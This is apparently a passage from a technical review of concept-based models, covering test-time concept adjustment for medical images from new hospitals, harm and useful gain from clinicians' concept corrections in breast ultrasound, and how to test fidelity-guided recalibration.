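Alignment couldn't have changed that 0.181. If P and Q are a person's average matrices for two movements, and E is the correction for that person, the distance δ used in the study satisfies

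δ(EPEᵀ, EQEᵀ) = δ(P, Q)

The correction moves all of a person's recordings together, so the distances between them don't change. With a different distance measure, to which this proof doesn't apply, agreement barely changed, from 0.234 before the correction to 0.236 after.

Notaro and colleagues warn against treating the gap between 0.181 and 0.423 as the amount of mismatch left to repair. Noise affects the two figures differently, so a gap would appear even if everyone had the same underlying pattern. Only the group's own dataset had enough people and movements for a reliable estimate.

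Subtracting each person's average gaze value would not fix the detector for the reversed fatigue user from the previous section, whose values of 0.3 and 0.7 are swapped. Both that person and the typical one average 0.5 over equal numbers of alert and fatigued windows. After subtraction, the typical person's values are −0.2 when alert and +0.2 when fatigued, and the reversed person's are the opposite, so the detector would still be wrong in every window for the reversed person. Even with an alert baseline like the fatigue study's, the head would have to learn what the reversal means for that person.

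### Four labelled images per class from a new hospital

A new hospital can often supply a handful of diagnosed images but no concept labels. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, use such images to decide which concepts the head should ignore. The study, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI, doesn't retrain anything:

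1. For each class, store the mean and standard deviation of every concept's activation on images from the original source.
2. Run the model on four or eight images per class from the new source.
3. For each class and concept, put the stored mean together with the new activations and calculate their standard deviation. Flag the concept for that class if the result is at least τ times the stored one. The paper sets τ to 1.4 for skin and 1.1 for blood cells.
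4. If a concept is flagged for more than half of the classes, multiply its activation by 0 from then on.
5. If it is flagged for fewer classes but was usually active in one of them, multiply its activation by 2.

In one set of blood-cell images, the cytoplasm is mostly blue, but in another a different stain makes it pink. A colour concept that helped with the first set may cause the head to make errors on the second.

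One reviewer asked which shifts the rule would miss, since it assumes that shifts increase the variation. Suppose a concept has a stored mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and every image from the new hospital gives 0.5. With four images, the calculated standard deviation is 0.12, which is above the blood-cell threshold of 0.11. With eight images, it falls to 0.09, so the additional evidence of the shift causes the rule to miss it. A test that compared the two means would not have this problem.

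Multiplying an activation doesn't correct it either. Doubling 0.7 gives 1.4, which can't be a probability, and multiplying by 0 makes the head treat the concept as absent, not unknown. Setting the concepts for hidden body parts to 0 caused many errors in the bird models for the same reason.

The table gives F1 scores for the task as percentages. VGG16 and ResNet34 are standard image networks. "With knowledge" means training also used clinical knowledge about the concepts. Fine-tuning used only task labels, with eight images per class for skin and four for blood cells.

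| New images and model | Unchanged | New method, 4 per class | New method, 8 per class | Fine-tuned | Original source, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, VGG16 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 56.6 | 75.3 → 57.1 |
| Blood cells (Raabin), VGG16 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 78.3 | 99.6 → 97.1 |
| Blood cells (Raabin), ResNet34 | 27.1 | 35.9 | 36.5 | 72.6 | 99.7 → 61.0 |
| Blood cells (Raabin), ResNet34 with knowledge | 10.2 | 22.9 | 24.2 | 75.8 | 99.7 → 69.9 |

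The new method kept its scores on the original source almost unchanged. It slightly beat fine-tuning on skin images but fell far behind it on the Raabin blood cells. One reviewer of the paper by He and colleagues said the gap between 22.9 and 75.8 on the blood cells suggested limited practical value. The reviewer also thought the concepts remained unreliable after such a large shift, and recommended rejection both before and after the reply to the reviews. The other two reviewers favoured acceptance.

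The researchers pointed out in their reply that fine-tuning had cut the F1 score on the original source to 69.9. But for VGG16 that score fell by only 2.5 points, while the score on the new images rose by 28. A hospital also usually knows which machine produced an image, so it could keep the old model for the old machine and use a fine-tuned copy for the new one.

Their other answer is stronger. On the skin images, the only images with concept labels for both sources, correcting concepts by hand improved the other models but did little for the fine-tuned ones or made them worse. This suggests that fine-tuning on task labels changed how the model used its concepts. Nobody could run the same test on the blood cells, so it is unknown whether the same thing happened to the model that scored 75.8.

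### When corrections do less harm

A doctor who corrects concepts by hand can repair a prediction without retraining the model, but some corrections make the prediction worse. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, examined training methods meant to prevent this. They measure a prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right diagnosis. For each correction they record the change in loss. **Harm** is the total of all the increases divided by the number of corrections, and **useful gain** is the same for the decreases. It follows that

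loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Harm from corrections can fall simply because a model responds less to every correction. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 50%. One correction raises this to 88% and another lowers it to 38%. A model that responded half as strongly to the same corrections, measured in log-odds, would reach 73% and 44%.

| Model | Harm | Useful gain | Loss after correction |
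|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Half response | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Ignores corrections | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The model that does not respond to its user's corrections causes no harm but has the worst result. Harm also looks lower when a model's initial prediction is worse. If a correction leaves two models at 60%, it counts as harm for the one that started at 70% and as a gain for the one that started at 55%.

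The clinical test used three collections of breast-ultrasound images, with expert labels for six features such as the shape and margin of a lump. Lai and colleagues compared two training methods, one that minimises the average loss over the possible corrections to an image and one that minimises the worst loss. They gave both models the same starting prediction so that the models differed only in how they responded to corrections.

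Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven combinations of training data and three test collections. But useful gain fell by more than harm did every time, so the corrected predictions were worse. With training and testing on the largest collection, for example, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073.

Worst-case training raised the loss after correction more on unfamiliar data. Averaged across the published results, the increase was 0.030 when the training data included the test collection and 0.100 when they didn't. A hospital that chose a model for its low harm could therefore see the largest increase in loss on unfamiliar data, where corrections matter most.

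For a fairer comparison, the researchers propose multiplying the ordinary model's response to every correction by a constant, chosen so that both models cause equal harm on one set of data. They then compare useful gain and loss on another set. If the results are the same, turning down the ordinary model's response works as well as the special training.

The researchers tried this on the CUB bird dataset with a training penalty on harm. With the starting predictions held fixed, the penalty left only 8.5% of the harm from single corrections and 9.3% of the useful gain. After matching, the average harm, gain and loss of the two models differed by less than 0.0005. When the researchers trained whole models with the penalty, harm was lower and loss was higher for all 80 sets of concepts they tried. The loss was higher almost entirely because the predictions were worse before any correction.

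The 21 ultrasound comparisons share images and models, so the evidence is less settled than 21 out of 21 suggests. In a separate test on 146 cases, the difference had the same direction but could have been chance. The result also depends on the starting prediction, and for one type of head it reversed when both models started from the worst-case model's prediction instead. The models were also poor at detecting concepts. On the largest collection, they did worse on every feature than always giving the most common answer, and worst-case training did more harm than good only where concept predictions were poor. But one would expect poor concept predictions after a fidelity flag.

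### Choosing whom to recalibrate

None of these studies shows that choosing cases by fidelity improves recalibration. Jamalifard and colleagues didn't test this, and Abeywickrama and colleagues only suggest, as future work, using low scores to choose segments for people to label. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) studies when an adapting model should use a limited number of labels, but only in ordinary classifiers without concepts. The MICCAI study comes closest because it changes only flagged concepts, but it compares the result with fine-tuning rather than with changing the same number of concepts at random.

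A simple before-and-after study would overstate the effect of repair, because people flagged for an unusually low score tend to score higher the next time anyway. P005 had a fidelity of 0.14 in a group that averaged 0.41. Given the earlier rough reliability estimates of 0.34 to 0.66, P005's expected score on a second recording is between 0.23 and 0.32 without any repair.

A better test would recalibrate a random half of the flagged people and a random half of the others, then measure everyone's task accuracy and signed concept correlations on new labelled windows. If recalibration helped the flagged people more than it helped the others, the flag would be useful for choosing whom to recalibrate.
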